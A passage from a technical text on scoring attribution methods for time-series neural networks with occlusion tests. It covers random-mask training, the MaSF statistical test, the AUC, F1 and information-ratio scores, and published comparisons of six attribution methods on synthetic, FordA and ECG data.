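One remedy is to give the network the mask as extra channels, with 1 for visible and 0 for hidden values. This doubles the number of channels and must be planned before training. The mask channels need not distort the attribution maps. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the sample and the reference input, so it gives the mask channels zero relevance if they are 1 in both.

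### A statistical test from language models

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) checked directly whether occluded inputs were familiar to their networks. They used RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. Such models are usually trained with 12% or 15% of the words hidden, but an occlusion test may hide up to 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning for a new task can also make the model lose its ability to handle the mask symbol.

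Madsen and colleagues therefore hid random words during fine-tuning. They left half of each batch intact. For each text in the other half, they drew a random share between 0% and 100% and hid about that share of the words. Across 16 datasets, this did not lower the average performance on intact texts, although training took roughly twice as many passes over the data. On two artificial question-answering datasets, the larger RoBERTa failed to learn the task in up to three of five runs.

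When every word is hidden, only the length of the text remains. A network should then do at least as well as always predicting the most frequent class. Networks fine-tuned in the usual way did worse than this on average, while networks trained with random masks reached this level.

For partly hidden texts, nobody knows what accuracy to expect, so Madsen and colleagues looked at the network's internal activations. They used MaSF, a test from Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*. MaSF starts from the hypothesis that an input is familiar and measures how unusual its activations would be if this were true. It works as follows:

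1. Apply random masks to a validation set, in the same way as in training, and run the network on it. For each unit in each layer, record the largest activation over all positions in the text.
2. Do the same for a text that an attribution method has masked. For each unit, compute the share of validation texts with a lower value and the share with a higher one. The smaller share is the unit's p-value, so a very low or very high activation gives a small p-value.
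3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method: sort the H values in ascending order and take the minimum of p_(i) × H/i. For 0.01, 0.04, 0.30 and 0.80, the candidates are 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.80, so the result is 0.04. Compare it with the results for the validation texts to get one p-value per layer.
4. Combine the L layers by Fisher's method, −2 Σ_l log p_l, and again compare the result with the validation texts. This gives one p-value for the whole text.
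5. Combine the p-values of all test texts by Simes's method. A result below 0.05 is evidence that at least some of the texts are unfamiliar.

The name stands for max, Simes and Fisher. Simes's method is good at finding a few very unusual units, while Fisher's adds up many small deviations. Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately for each attribution method and each amount of masking, because random masks differ from masks guided by relevance.

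The masked texts were consistently compatible with the training distribution only for networks trained with random masks. The difference between these networks and ordinarily fine-tuned ones was smaller on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. Madsen and colleagues suspect that its 7,542 training examples were too few for ordinary fine-tuning to make the network forget the mask symbol. On a few datasets, including the artificial bAbI-2, texts masked at 100% failed the test even though the networks had trained with random masks.

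Madsen and colleagues blame the test for these failures, because fully masked texts are rare in the validation data and the networks classified them as well as could be expected. I think the test worked correctly. Fully masked texts were possible but rare in training too, so their activations really were unusual. The networks still gave sensible outputs, which shows that an unusual input doesn't always lead to a bad output.

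Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. As Madsen and colleagues point out, no statistical test can prove that inputs are familiar, because familiarity is the null hypothesis. Haroush and colleagues warn that a few abnormal activations can go undetected when combined with many normal ones. They developed MaSF to recognize images from a different dataset, which is a much larger change than an unusual arrangement of gaps.

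### Using the test on time series

The procedure carries over to time series with few changes. Time steps replace words, and the units are the filters of a convolutional network or the components of a recurrent network's state. Haroush and colleagues describe the method as applicable to any deep network, but four details need attention.

The first step keeps only each filter's largest activation over time. If noise fills the gaps, many filters will have their largest output in a noisy stretch, whether the gap is 7 steps long or 100, so the maximum depends little on the gap's length. Haroush and colleagues also tried the mean, and it makes sense to record both for time series.

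The validation series should have the same share of their values occluded as the series being tested. Madsen and colleagues compared each masked text with validation texts that had anywhere from none to all of their words hidden. Few activations look unusual against such a varied collection. To find out whether hiding one whole wave is unfamiliar to the network, we should compare the occluded series with validation series that have the same share hidden at random.

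Some changes in activation are also legitimate. If we hide all signs of right bundle branch block, the units that respond to them should become less active, and the recording should start to resemble one without the block. Haroush and colleagues have a version of the test that allows for this by computing a p-value for each class and keeping the largest, so it rejects an input only if it fits none of the classes.

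Finally, the test needs plenty of held-out data. Activations on the training set depend on the weights that the network learned from it, so the last comparison must use other series. With n validation series, the smallest meaningful p-value is about 1/(n + 1). If we set aside 500 FordA series for validation and test the 1,320 occluded series in the test set, Simes's combined p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least 53 of the test series are more extreme than every validation series. The test would miss a problem that affects 3% of the series.

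### Checks to run before scoring

A few simpler checks need no statistical theory and will catch most serious problems:

1. Plot accuracy against the hidden fraction, from 0% to 80%, for random masks. Do this for the prepared network and for an ordinary one. The prepared network's accuracy should fall gradually and stay above the ordinary network's. Repeat the check with single gaps as long as those the attribution maps produce.

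2. Among the occluded series from the first check, compare the network's probabilities with the actual frequencies. If it gives 200 recordings a probability near 0.7 for the block, about 140 of them should have it. A network that has merely lost evidence should become less certain. Many confident mistakes, especially if they favour one class, suggest that it is treating the gaps as evidence.

3. Run the network on a thousand series of pure noise. The outputs should lie close to the share of each class in the training data and vary little between draws. If training stopped at 80% occlusion, a bad result here doesn't invalidate tests with less hidden, so repeat the check at 80%.

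4. Apply the mask from each attribution map to a different series. This keeps the shape of the gaps but breaks their connection with the informative steps. If accuracy falls much further than with random masks of the same size, the shape is probably at fault. The heart recordings need an extra step because all the beats are aligned: a mask from one patient covers the same part of another patient's beat, so it should also be shifted in time.

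5. For each unit, record the range of activations on randomly occluded validation series, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. Then count how many units fall outside their range when an attribution map guides the occlusion. Held-out series with random masks will also have some units outside, so use their count as the baseline. A large excess in one layer shows where the unfamiliar input starts to have an effect.

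It also helps to train two or three specialist networks, each on one fixed mask typical of the maps, such as the same 100 steps hidden in every series. A fixed gap carries no information about the class, so a specialist's accuracy shows how much evidence the remaining values hold. If the prepared network is less accurate under the same mask, it may not be using that evidence, which is the kind of dependence the occlusion test is meant to find. The second check helps distinguish this from an artefact, because a network that does not use the remaining evidence should be uncertain rather than confidently wrong. If the errors are confident, the remedy is to add gaps of that shape to the training, retrain the network and recompute its attribution maps before scoring any method.

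## Running the occlusion test and computing the scores

Once the network can handle hidden values, the test is simple. Turbé and colleagues summarize its results in two scores and also check whether a value's relevance is proportional to its effect. Some small choices in the formulas change the scores a lot, so this section works through them with numbers.

### From a relevance map to occluded series

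The test starts with a relevance map for the predicted class. Turbé and colleagues compute relevance for the softmax output S, although many attribution methods are usually applied to the raw numbers z. They cite Srinivas and Fleuret, who argue that the raw numbers can reveal little about how the network tells classes apart. With two classes, for example, the probability depends only on the difference z₁ − z₂. An input value that raises both raw numbers by 1 has positive relevance for z₁ but no effect on the probability. A map computed from z₁ but tested on S would look wrong even if it explained z₁ perfectly.

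The next step is to discard all values with zero or negative relevance, because the test only measures what the network uses in favour of the class. If we kept the negative ones, we might hide one value with a relevance of 0.3 and another with −0.3, and the output may stay the same although both values matter. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that current metrics for time series let opposing contributions cancel out like this, and so fail to show that Integrated Gradients finds both kinds. The test of Turbé and colleagues avoids the cancellation but leaves the negative relevances untested. We can test them separately by hiding the values with the most negative relevance and checking that the output rises, as it did in Brocki and Chung's experiments.

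We then hide a share k of the positive values, from the top or the bottom of the ranking, for k = 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95, and finally k = 1. In the formulas, Q(p) is the p-quantile of the positive relevances, meaning that a share p of them lies below it:

top-first: replace x_{m,t} with noise if r_{m,t} ≥ Q(1 − k)

bottom-first: replace x_{m,t} with noise if 0 < r_{m,t} ≤ Q(k)

The formula that Turbé and colleagues print for bottom-first occlusion omits the condition 0 < r_{m,t}. Without it, the first step would also hide every value with negative relevance, perhaps half the series. The omission is probably a slip, since their text describes both orders as hiding only values with positive relevance. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) defines both orders that way.

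Because k is a share of the positive values, the same k can hide very different amounts for different methods. One of the heart recordings has 12 leads with 450 time steps each, or 5,400 values. If a map marks 2,700 of them as positive, k = 0.05 hides 135 values, or 2.5% of the recording. If another map marks only 540, k = 0.05 hides 27 values, or 0.5%. Turbé and colleagues therefore plot the results against the hidden fraction of all values, Ñ = N̄/(M × T), where N̄ is the number of hidden values.

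The whole procedure looks like this:

```
for each test series X:
    S0 = the network's probability for the predicted class
    for each noise draw:
        Z = a series of N(0, 1) noise with the same shape as X
        for each attribution method:
            P = positions with positive relevance, highest first
            for k in 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95, 1:
                n = k times the length of P, rounded
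                top-first:    copy Z into the first n positions of P
                bottom-first: copy Z into the last n positions of P
                run the network on each altered series to get S
                record (S0 - S) / S0 against n / (M * T)
```

The loop over noise draws and the shared noise series Z are additions to the published procedure. With a shared Z, two methods that hide the same values get exactly the same output, so differences between methods can't come from differences in the noise. The top-first and bottom-first curves also end at the same point, because both orders hide all the positive values at k = 1.

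### The normalized score drop

The quantity on the vertical axis is the normalized score drop:

S̃ = (S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X)

X is the intact series and X̄ the occluded one. Suppose top-first occlusion gives these outputs (the numbers in this and the following examples are invented):

| Hidden fraction Ñ | Output S | Normalized score drop S̃ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
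| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.8 |

The map marks 30% of the values as positive, so the curve stops at 0.3. The example uses three steps instead of eleven to keep the arithmetic short.

Dividing by S(X) makes a fall from 0.90 to 0.45 count the same as a fall from 0.60 to 0.30. S̃ can't exceed 1, but it becomes negative, possibly by a large amount, if hiding values raises the output. If the class being explained has a probability of 0.1 and hiding values raises it to 0.8, S̃ is −7, and one such series cancels out ten others with S̃ = 0.7. This is a good reason to explain the predicted class. With two classes, its probability is at least 0.5, so S̃ can't be lower than −1.

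The normalization does not correct for how certain the network was before occlusion. Suppose the raw outputs of a two-class network differ by 7, which gives a probability of 0.999. If hiding the top-ranked values lowers the difference by 3, the probability is still 0.982 and S̃ is less than 0.02. If the difference starts at 2, the same reduction lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.27, and S̃ is 0.69. A small drop for one recording may therefore mean that the network was very certain to begin with rather than that the map is bad. This affects comparisons between attribution methods less than comparisons between recordings, because all the methods are tested on the same recordings.

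### The area under the top-first curve

AUCS̃top is the area under the top-first curve, after adding a point at Ñ = 1 with the same drop as at k = 1. In the example, the added point is (1, 0.8), and a straight line connects it to the last measured point, (0.3, 0.8). The area of each piece is its width times the average of the drops at its two ends:

- from 0 to 0.1: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- from 0.1 to 0.2: 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055
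- from 0.2 to 0.3: 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075
- from 0.3 to 1: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

The total is 0.71, and 0.56 of it comes from a stretch in which the test never hid anything.

Turbé and colleagues add the point because attribution methods mark different numbers of values as positive. Without it, a method could raise its score by marking useless values. Suppose a second map differs from the first only in giving slight positive relevance to another 20% of the values, which have no effect on the output. Its curve stays at 0.8 from Ñ = 0.3 to Ñ = 0.5. Without the added point, its area is 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.31, about twice that of the first map. With the added point, both maps score 0.71.

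With the added point, maps also score higher if they achieve a large drop by hiding few values. If a third map reaches the same drops of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 but hides 20%, 40% and 60% of the values, its area is 0.62 with the point and 0.30 without it. Without the point, it would rank above the first map, whose area is 0.15, even though the first map reaches the same drops by hiding half as many values.

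Including the point is better than leaving it out, but it makes the score depend mostly on the final drop and little on the order. For example, suppose we reverse the first map's ranking and keep the same positive values. Top-first occlusion of the reversed map is the same as bottom-first occlusion of the original. If the drops are now 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8, the measured part of the area falls from 0.15 to 0.065, but the other 0.56 doesn't change. The score falls from 0.71 to 0.625, so the worst possible order loses only 12% of the score.

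AUCS̃top therefore mainly measures whether a map has the right values among its positive ones, especially if the map is sparse. But a doctor who looks at only the most relevant 5% of a heartbeat also needs the positive values to be in the right order. The start of the curve is more informative for this purpose. We can compare the drop at the same Ñ for every method, say at 0.05 and 0.1, as long as every map has at least that many positive values.

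### F1S̃, with and without the added point

A good map should also give its lowest relevances to values that hardly matter, so that the bottom-first curve stays low for as long as possible. Turbé and colleagues combine both requirements in one score, much as Fid⁺ and Fid⁻ cover them separately:

F1S̃ = AUCS̃top × (1 − AUCS̃bottom) / (AUCS̃top + (1 − AUCS̃bottom))

The paper describes this as a harmonic mean, but the harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab/(a + b), and the printed formula lacks the factor 2. Its maximum is therefore 0.5, not 1. This doesn't affect the ranking of methods, but a reader who assumes a scale from 0 to 1 would think a score of 0.3 is worse than it is.

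Turbé and colleagues add the extra point to the top-first curve but do not say whether they also add it to the bottom-first curve. In the example, the bottom-first drops are 0, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.8, so adding the point raises the area from 0.065 to 0.625. The table gives F1S̃ for the three possible versions. The last two columns repeat the calculation for the reversed ranking and for the map with 20% useless values added at the bottom of the ranking.

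| Added point on | Top-first area | Bottom-first area | F1S̃ | Reversed ranking | Useless values added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both curves | 0.71 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Top-first curve only | 0.71 | 0.065 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Neither curve | 0.15 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

All three versions have drawbacks. Leaving out the point makes F1S̃ more sensitive to the order, but nearly doubles the score when a map marks useless values as positive. If a share p of the values is positive, this version can't exceed p/(1 + p), so a perfect map scores at most 0.23 if it marks 30% of the values as positive and at most 0.44 if it marks 80%.

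With the point on both curves, a larger final drop can lower the score. For example, suppose a map marks 30% of the values and orders them perfectly, so that the top-first curve reaches its final value at once and the bottom-first curve stays at zero until the last moment. F1S̃ is then 0.23 if the final drop is 1, but 0.30 if it is only 0.65, because with the added point a smaller drop also reduces the area under the bottom-first curve.

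If the point is only on the top-first curve, useless values make no difference and the maximum of 0.5 can be reached. However, the bottom-first area of a sparse map is then close to zero regardless of its order, so F1S̃ adds little to AUCS̃top.

Turbé and colleagues seem not to have used the published AUCS̃top in their formula for F1S̃. For KernelShap on the convolutional network for heart recordings, they report an AUCS̃top of 0.025 and an F1S̃ of −0.006. The formula can't give a negative score with that AUCS̃top, because the area under the bottom-first curve can't exceed 1 and so both factors would be positive or zero. For Shapley Value Sampling on the Transformer, they report an AUCS̃top of 0.619 and an F1S̃ of 0.228. With these values, the formula implies a bottom-first area of 0.64, which would mean that the reversed ranking was better than the original.

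The original study may have obtained these figures by computing F1S̃ from curves without the added point, or by computing it for each series and then averaging. Wei and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that study, average the drops over all series before computing the areas, and do not mention the added point. Anyone comparing new F1S̃ values with the published ones should check the InterpretTime code for both choices.

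The order of averaging also affects AUCS̃top. Suppose the drop rises in a straight line to 0.8 at Ñ = 0.1 for one series and to 0.2 at Ñ = 0.5 for another. With the added point, their areas are 0.76 and 0.15, which average 0.455. If we first average the drops and hidden fractions at each k, the curve rises to 0.5 at Ñ = 0.3, and its area is 0.425. Both orders are valid, but computing an area for each series is more useful because it also shows how much the series differ.

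For a new comparison, it seems best to report the top-first and bottom-first areas separately, along with the share of positive values and the curves, because a single number that combines these is hard to interpret.

### Is relevance proportional to effect?

Both scores depend only on the order of the relevances, so squaring every positive relevance in a map would not change them. Turbé and colleagues call this part of the test relevance identification. They distinguish it from relevance attribution, which concerns whether a value with twice the relevance also has twice the effect.

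To examine relevance attribution, they compare the share of the relevance that top-first occlusion has hidden with the share of the drop that it has caused. The share of the relevance is the time information content, or TIC:

TIC(k) = (sum of the relevances in the top share k) / (sum of all positive relevances)

The share of the drop is the adjusted normalized drop S̃_A, which takes the drop after hiding all the positive values as 100%:

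S̃_A(k) = (S(X) − S(X̄_k)) / (S(X) − S(X̄_{k=1}))

X̄_k is the series with the top share k hidden. The information ratio IR is S̃_A divided by TIC. According to Turbé and colleagues, IR should equal 1 for every k, so a plot of S̃_A against TIC should follow the diagonal. The method assigned too much importance to the hidden values if the ratio is below 1, and too little if it is above 1.

Suppose a map has four positive relevances, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and we hide the top two values. TIC is (0.4 + 0.3)/1 = 0.7. If the output is 0.9 for the intact series, 0.5 with the top two values hidden and 0.1 with all four hidden, then S̃_A = (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. The ratio S̃_A/TIC is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The map gave too much relevance to the top two values, since they had 70% of the positive relevance but hiding them caused only half of the drop.

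TIC has to count the same values that the test hides. It would not do so under the printed definition, which takes the quantile over all relevances, including negative ones. If the map also had four negative relevances, the top half of all eight values would be the four positive ones, and TIC would be 1 although the test had hidden only two of them. Taking the quantile over only the positive relevances, as in top-first occlusion, avoids this.

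S̃_A can also become very large when its denominator, the drop in output with all positive values hidden, is close to zero. For example, if the output is 0.90 for the intact series, 0.80 with the top half hidden and 0.88 with all positive values hidden, S̃_A is 0.10/0.02 = 5. A few such series can dominate an average. It is safer to average the drops over many series before dividing, or to leave out series whose final drop is close to zero.

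A map can be well proportioned, with a ratio of 1, and still miss nearly everything the network uses. For example, if hiding all four values lowers the output only from 0.90 to 0.88, and hiding the top two lowers it to 0.886, the ratio is exactly 1.

### What the expected diagonal assumes

Turbé and colleagues found that none of the six attribution methods followed the diagonal. They conclude that relevance is more a ranking than a measure of effect, so a value with a relevance of 0.1 need not account for 10% of the prediction. But this is a criticism of the methods only if accurate relevances would have followed the diagonal.

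The argument for the diagonal starts from additivity. As Turbé and colleagues write in their supplement, the output for the intact series is a constant φ₀ plus all the relevances:

S(X) = φ₀ + (sum of positive relevances) + (sum of negative relevances)

They then assume that hiding the top share k simply removes the relevances of the hidden values from this sum:

S(X̄_k) = φ₀ + (sum of positive relevances not hidden) + (sum of negative relevances)

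Subtracting the second line from the first gives a drop equal to the sum of the hidden relevances. Dividing by the drop for k = 1 gives S̃_A = TIC.

Additivity justifies the first equation but not the second, because it guarantees nothing about series that mix real values with noise. To justify the second, we must also assume that noise has the same effect as the reference input and that the visible values keep their relevance when others are occluded.

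The heart recordings violate the assumption about noise. The noise in the test has a mean of 0, but most of the methods used the average heartbeat as the reference, and it is far from 0 at the tall spike. Take a model so simple that nothing else can go wrong:

S = 0.2 + 0.1 x₁ + 0.2 x₂

Let x₁ be 3 at the spike, where the average is 2, and let x₂ be 1 at a time when the average is 0. The output is 0.7. With the average as the reference, the relevances are 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1 and 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2, so x₂ ranks first and has two thirds of the relevance. On average, replacing x₂ with noise lowers the output by 0.2, and replacing both lowers it by 0.5. S̃_A is 0.4 and the ratio is 0.4/0.67 = 0.6, although the relevances are exactly right for their reference.

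With a reference of 0, the relevances are 0.3 and 0.2, x₁ ranks first, and the ratio is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The choice of reference therefore changes both the ranking and the ratio, so a method can score worse even on AUCS̃top because it measures contributions against something other than the noise in the test.

For a linear model, the reference only needs to equal the mean of the noise. A neural network may respond differently to a flat line at 0 and to noise around 0, so its reference should also consist of noise series. GradientShap and DeepLiftShap can use such series directly. For the other methods, we can compute a map for each of several noise series and average the maps. The relevances and the test then measure the same kind of absence, but the explanation also changes, which may be a drawback if users had a reason to compare a patient's heartbeat with the average one.

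The assumption that visible values keep their relevance fails in any network that combines its inputs nonlinearly. For example, the earlier network that can detect the block from either of two leads might output 0.9 when at least one is visible and 0.1 when neither is. The Shapley value divides the difference of 0.8 equally, so each lead gets 0.4. Hiding one lead doesn't change the output, so S̃_A is 0 while TIC is 0.5, and their ratio is 0. If the network instead needs both leads, each still gets 0.4, but hiding one causes the whole drop, so S̃_A is 1 and the ratio is 2. The Shapley values are exact in both cases, but they average over all orders of hiding the leads, whereas the test uses only one.

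A ratio different from 1 can thus come from wrong relevances, from a mismatch between reference and noise, or from a network whose inputs are redundant or depend on each other. The plot alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but it does support the practical advice of Turbé and colleagues not to assume that hiding a value with a relevance of 0.1 will lower the output by 0.1.

### Repeating the noise

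Each occluded series contains random noise, so the classifier's output varies from draw to draw. Turbé and colleagues do not mention repeated draws, while Wei and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. The number of draws needed depends on how the score will be used.

Comparing methods on a large test set takes few noise draws per series, but answering a doctor's question about one recording takes many. Suppose a method's area varies with a standard deviation of 0.25 between series and 0.10 between noise draws for the same series. With one draw per series, the standard error of the average over 1,000 series is √((0.25² + 0.10²)/1000) = 0.0085, and ten draws reduce it only to 0.0080. For a single patient's map, one draw leaves an uncertainty of 0.10, and 25 draws reduce it to 0.02.

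The draws take little computation compared with the maps. Each draw requires 21 runs of the network per series and method: ten for each order and one for k = 1, which both orders share. Ten draws plus the intact series make 211 runs. Shapley Value Sampling with 25 random orders needs about 135,000 runs to explain one heart recording with 5,400 values. Treating neighbouring values as one unit reduces this number. Serramazza and colleagues, who criticized the efficiency of InterpretTime, grouped consecutive time points within each channel and found that this shortened the running time and improved the attribution methods' results. With groups of ten time steps, the heart recording has 540 units, and 25 orders take about 13,500 runs.

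### A fair random ranking

Turbé and colleagues compare every method with a random assignment of relevance. This comparison is necessary because hiding enough values lowers the output, whatever order they are hidden in. But AUCS̃top also depends on how many values have positive relevance, so the random assignment needs a rule for how many to make positive.

Suppose that hiding values at random lowers the output linearly, with S̃ = 0.5 × Ñ. If the random relevances are all positive, the curve rises from 0 to 0.5 and its area is 0.25. If only 30% of them are positive, the curve ends at a drop of 0.15, and the area with the added point is 0.13. A method with a score of 0.20 would score lower than the first random ranking but higher than the second.

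The fairest solution is to shuffle each method's own map, which keeps the same relevances and number of positive values but puts them at random positions. This gives each method its own random baseline. Because shuffling scatters the gaps, a second control that shifts the whole map along the time axis is also worth adding, as suggested earlier for networks left unchanged.

With a thousand series, one shuffle per series is enough for the average. For a single series, it is better to use a hundred or more shuffles and count how many score at least as well as the real map. If only two out of 200 do, the map's score is unlikely to be due to chance.

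### Reporting the spread

An average can obscure large differences between series. In an example from Wei and colleagues, hiding the top 15% of the positive values lowers the output by 66% on average, but hardly at all for some series. A report should therefore give the median and quartiles of the areas as well as the mean, or plot all the areas.

To compare two methods, we should calculate the difference between their areas for each series and then average the differences. Suppose the mean areas are 0.62 and 0.58 over 1,000 series, and each method's areas have a standard deviation of 0.25. If we treated the two sets of areas as unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be 0.011. But some series have large drops under every method and others have small ones, so the differences vary much less than the areas do. If their standard deviation is 0.10, the standard error is only 0.003.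 We should treat series from the same patient as a group, because they are not independent.

These standard errors apply to one trained network. Turbé and colleagues trained one network per architecture and dataset, so their scores don't show whether the methods would rank the same after training from different random starting weights. A hospital choosing a method for the network it already uses doesn't need to know this, but a researcher recommending a method for all Transformers should repeat the training several times and report how much the scores vary between networks.

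## What the comparisons of attribution methods found

### Six methods on nine networks

Turbé and colleagues applied all six attribution methods to each of their nine prepared networks. The table shows the area under the top-first curve, AUCS̃top, for each method and for a random ranking:

| Network, data | DeepLift | DeepLiftShap | GradientShap | Integrated Gradients | KernelShap | Shapley Value Sampling | Random |
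|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, synthetic | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.291 | 0.554 | 0.302 |
| Bi-LSTM, FordA | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.380 | 0.181 |
| Bi-LSTM, ECG | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.262 | 0.326 | 0.099 | 0.348 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional, synthetic | 0.626 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.659 | 0.335 | 0.757 | 0.312 |
| Convolutional, FordA | 0.483 | 0.487 | 0.419 | 0.485 | 0.247 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
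| Convolutional, ECG | 0.280 | 0.465 | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.025 | 0.341 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, synthetic | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.943 | 0.929 | 0.362 | 0.943 | 0.407 |
| Transformer, FordA | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.272 | 0.650 | 0.248 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.441 | 0.539 | 0.584 | 0.581 | 0.150 | 0.619 | 0.156 |

Shapley Value Sampling comes first in seven rows and ties with GradientShap for first in an eighth. It falls short only on the convolutional network for heart recordings, where it comes third with 0.341, well behind DeepLiftShap with 0.465.

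In five of the seven rows it wins, its lead is only 0.012 to 0.040. Each row comes from one trained network, so a second training run could easily reverse a lead that small. Its only large lead is for the Transformer on FordA, where it scores 0.650 against 0.438 for Integrated Gradients.

Shapley Value Sampling also has the best combined score, F1S̃, for the Bi-LSTMs and Transformers, but DeepLiftShap has the best for all three convolutional networks. For the convolutional networks on synthetic data and FordA, the choice between the two methods therefore depends on which score we trust. For the convolutional network on heart recordings, DeepLiftShap does better on both scores.

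Scores are comparable only within a row. A random ranking gets 0.407 on the Transformer for synthetic data and 0.047 on the convolutional network for heart recordings, so the networks differ greatly in how strongly they react to any occlusion. The high scores in the Transformer rows don't show that Transformers are easier to explain.

### Why KernelShap did so badly

Turbé and colleagues write that hiding the top-ranked values systematically lowers the output more than hiding random values. Their results seem to contradict this for KernelShap, which scores below the random ranking in four of the nine rows. One of those rows is for the Transformer on synthetic data (0.362 against 0.407 for the random ranking), the same network whose curves they cite to support the claim.

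Both statements can be true if the random ranking gives all values positive relevance and KernelShap does not. Suppose the drop in output under random occlusion grows linearly to 0.8 when everything is hidden, which gives an area of 0.40. Another method marks only half of the values as positive, and its drop grows linearly to 0.45 when that half is hidden, compared with 0.40 for the random ranking at the same amount of occlusion. The method is ahead at every amount of occlusion that the test measures for it. But the added point extends its curve as a flat line at 0.45, so its area is only 0.34.

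Even so, KernelShap barely beat chance, which makes it of little use. KernelShap and Shapley Value Sampling estimate the same Shapley values, and Turbé and colleagues gave them the same reference input, so exact estimates would have produced identical maps. The difference between their scores, 0.362 and 0.943, must therefore come from estimation errors, probably because KernelShap ran the network too few times.

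If the study kept Captum's default of 25 mixtures, KernelShap had to fit 3,000 coefficients to 25 outputs for each synthetic series, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. The results across datasets are consistent with this explanation. KernelShap beats the random ranking on all three networks for FordA, where a series has 500 values. Its four failures are all on the synthetic and heart data, where a sample has 3,000 or 5,400 values. The table is a good reason not to use KernelShap with few mixtures on long series, but it is weak evidence about how KernelShap performs with enough of them.

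### Drops too large for lost information

The highest scores in the table raise a doubt about the test. The two classes in the synthetic data are about equally common, so a network with no evidence left should give each class a probability of about 0.5, and the normalized score drop should also be about 0.5. But three methods reach areas above 0.92 on the Transformer. The output must have fallen to less than a tenth of its original value on average, which means that the network gave the opposite class a high probability.

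Some of this could be legitimate, because the class depends on whether the frequencies of two added waves, each between 10 and 50, add up to at least 60. If they are 50 and 12 and the test hides only the first wave, the visible 12 makes a total of 60 unlikely, so even an ideal network would switch to the other class. In other cases the visible wave supports the original class, and hiding both waves lowers the output more than hiding one.

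If the test always hid whichever wave or waves would lower an ideal network's output most, the output would fall from 1 to about 0.42, averaged over all pairs of frequencies. Hiding only part of a wave would not lower the output, because an ideal network could still identify the frequency from the rest.

The Transformer's 0.943 is far above this limit. Either the noise itself pushes the output toward the other class, or the network classifies a partly hidden wave as one with a different frequency. Losing information would not by itself cause either error, and masks that cover a whole wave while leaving most of the series visible were extremely rare in training. The claim that the drop cannot come from a distribution shift is therefore too strong, at least for this network. The top-ranked values clearly affect its output, but part of a method's score may reflect how well it finds the places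 where noise causes wrong predictions.

### The single lead and the size of the relevances

The Transformer for heart recordings seemed to diagnose right bundle branch block almost entirely from a single lead. This result comes from a map made with Shapley Value Sampling. The method scored 0.619 on this network, against 0.156 for a random ranking, so it generally finds values that the network depends on. That makes the result more credible.

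However, the score is an average over many recordings, while the finding concerns one pattern. A more direct check would hide the whole lead in every recording that shows the block, and then hide the other eleven leads instead. If the network relies on that one lead, it should stop diagnosing the block when the lead is hidden, and should usually still diagnose it when the other eleven are hidden. This check would be reliable only if the network had been trained with gaps that cover whole leads.

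None of the six methods assigned relevance in proportion to the effect of occlusion. The size of the mismatch differed between networks and between datasets, so no single correction factor could convert relevances into predicted drops.

### How much the drops vary between series

A doctor needs to know whether the map for one patient's recording is right, and a good average doesn't guarantee this. Wei and colleagues therefore studied how the drop varies between series. They compared the same six methods and three architectures on 20 public datasets and a four-channel version of the synthetic data. The public datasets range from pen strokes with 8 time steps to light curves of stars with 1,024, and have up to 30 channels and ten classes.

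Their main example uses DeepSHAP (their name for DeepLiftShap) on the synthetic data, where hiding the top 15% of values caused an average drop of 0.66. In two of the four series they show, DeepSHAP placed the highest relevance inside an added wave, and the drop was large. In the other two, it scattered the highest relevance over the whole series, and the output hardly changed. Since the class depends only on the waves, the scattered maps probably missed what the network used.

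To measure such differences, they use the skewness and kurtosis of the drops. For L series with drops d₁, …, d_L and mean drop d̄, let

κ_i = (1/L) Σ_n (d_n − d̄)^i

skewness = κ₃ / κ₂^(3/2)

excess kurtosis = κ₄ / κ₂² − 3

Skewness is negative if most drops lie near the top of the range and a few are much smaller. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a normal distribution and high if most drops lie close together with a few far away. Wei and colleagues regard an attribution method as robust if its drops have strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis. They compute both for each hidden share k, rescale them between 0 and 1, and take the area under each curve. They reverse the skewness so that larger is better.

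Neither quantity depends on how large the drops are, as some invented cases show:

| Drops across the series | Mean | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 90% of series, 0 for the rest | 0.81 | −2.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 for 90% of series, 0 for the rest | 0.27 | −2.7 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 for 10% of series, 0 for the rest | 0.09 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.2 |

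The third case has the same kurtosis as the first, although the method fails on 90% of the series. KernelShap showed this pattern when Wei and colleagues averaged results over synthetic data with and without added noise. It had the highest kurtosis score of the six methods on the convolutional network (0.97 out of 1) and the Bi-LSTM (0.99), but the lowest average drop on both. Its kurtosis was high because it failed consistently, with drops clustered tightly around zero.

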